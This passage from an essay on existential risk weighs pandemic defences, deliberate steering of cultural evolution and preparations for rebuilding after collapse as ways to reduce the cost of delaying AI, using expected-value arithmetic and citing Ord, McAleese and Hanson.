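**Defences against engineered plagues** could matter a great deal if Alexander is right that synthetic biology will most likely kill us. McAleese cites Ord's much lower estimate of about a one-in-thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century. Defences that removed four-fifths of the risk would lower it by 20 percentage points if it started at 25%, but by fewer than three if it started at Ord's estimate.

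Nobody can test a defence against a plague that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence comes from natural diseases. Scientists had Covid-19 vaccines in use within a year of publishing the virus's genome, and New Zealand kept most of its people uninfected until they could be vaccinated. These are encouraging signs that at least some people would survive, which is what matters for *e*. But an attacker could release a pathogen in many places at once, or choose one that spreads for months before anyone falls ill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and stockpiled masks and better ventilation would help against almost any airborne germ.

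Such defences also make it safer to wait for AI. McAleese makes the same point about reducing other existential risks in general. If they cut the century's risk of extinction by plague from 25% to 5%, a two-year delay has to lower AI risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, instead of 0.5, to offset the risk of plague during the delay. The defences remove much of the reason to hurry, though they don't make AI unnecessary.

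**Changing how cultures evolve.** Hanson blames low fertility on weak selection among cultures, and he now prefers to steer culture deliberately. In *the end of culture*, a 2026 post, he sets aside as "terrible or infeasible options" both letting society collapse and splitting the world into many insular units, which would create more distinct cultures. To steer culture, people would first learn to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies, where success would be profitable. They would also need governments that better achieve the goals they are given, such as *futarchy*, in which betting markets predict which policies will work. And they would have to care more about whether their culture survives, or at least about goals that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space.

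Hanson says none of this is easy. He thinks cultural decay is now the main way companies lose value, so the remedy hasn't yet worked even for them. One of his readers, who had worked with several firms, thought starting a new company was almost always easier than repairing the culture of an old one. Another pointed out that a company can decide who belongs to it and what it is for, and a modern society can't easily do either. The remedy is still a research programme, but if it worked, it would lower *d* more thoroughly than payments to parents, because it would correct other harmful customs too.

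A much more modest policy is to leave alone the unusual cultures that already exist, such as the Amish. Tolerating them places little burden on other people and makes recovery more likely. But it could seriously harm some of the children in these communities if it meant letting the community deny them an education or make it hard to leave.

**Preparing to rebuild.** Survivors of a sudden collapse would need seeds, tools and instructions they could follow without electricity. Norway's seed vault on Svalbard stores duplicates from seed collections around the world. When the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from a collection near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the vault in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. But they had laboratories, aircraft and peaceful neighbouring countries, which survivors of a worldwide collapse wouldn't have.

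Even a small improvement would be valuable on the total view. In the same example with 100 billion flourishing lives, raising the chance of recovery by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to *D*. With a 50% chance of decline, this adds 0.05 to the value of not building AI, which favours not building it as much as a five-percentage-point increase in AI risk would. The same preparations would help after a nuclear war or an AI disaster that left survivors, so they would still have some benefit if people build AI.

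Seed vaults and printed manuals would help less in a slow decline, because people would keep their farms and libraries for centuries. A shrinking society is more likely to lose skills that only a few hundred people have, such as making advanced computer chips. It could pay some of these people to keep practising and train successors after the market for their work became too small to support them.
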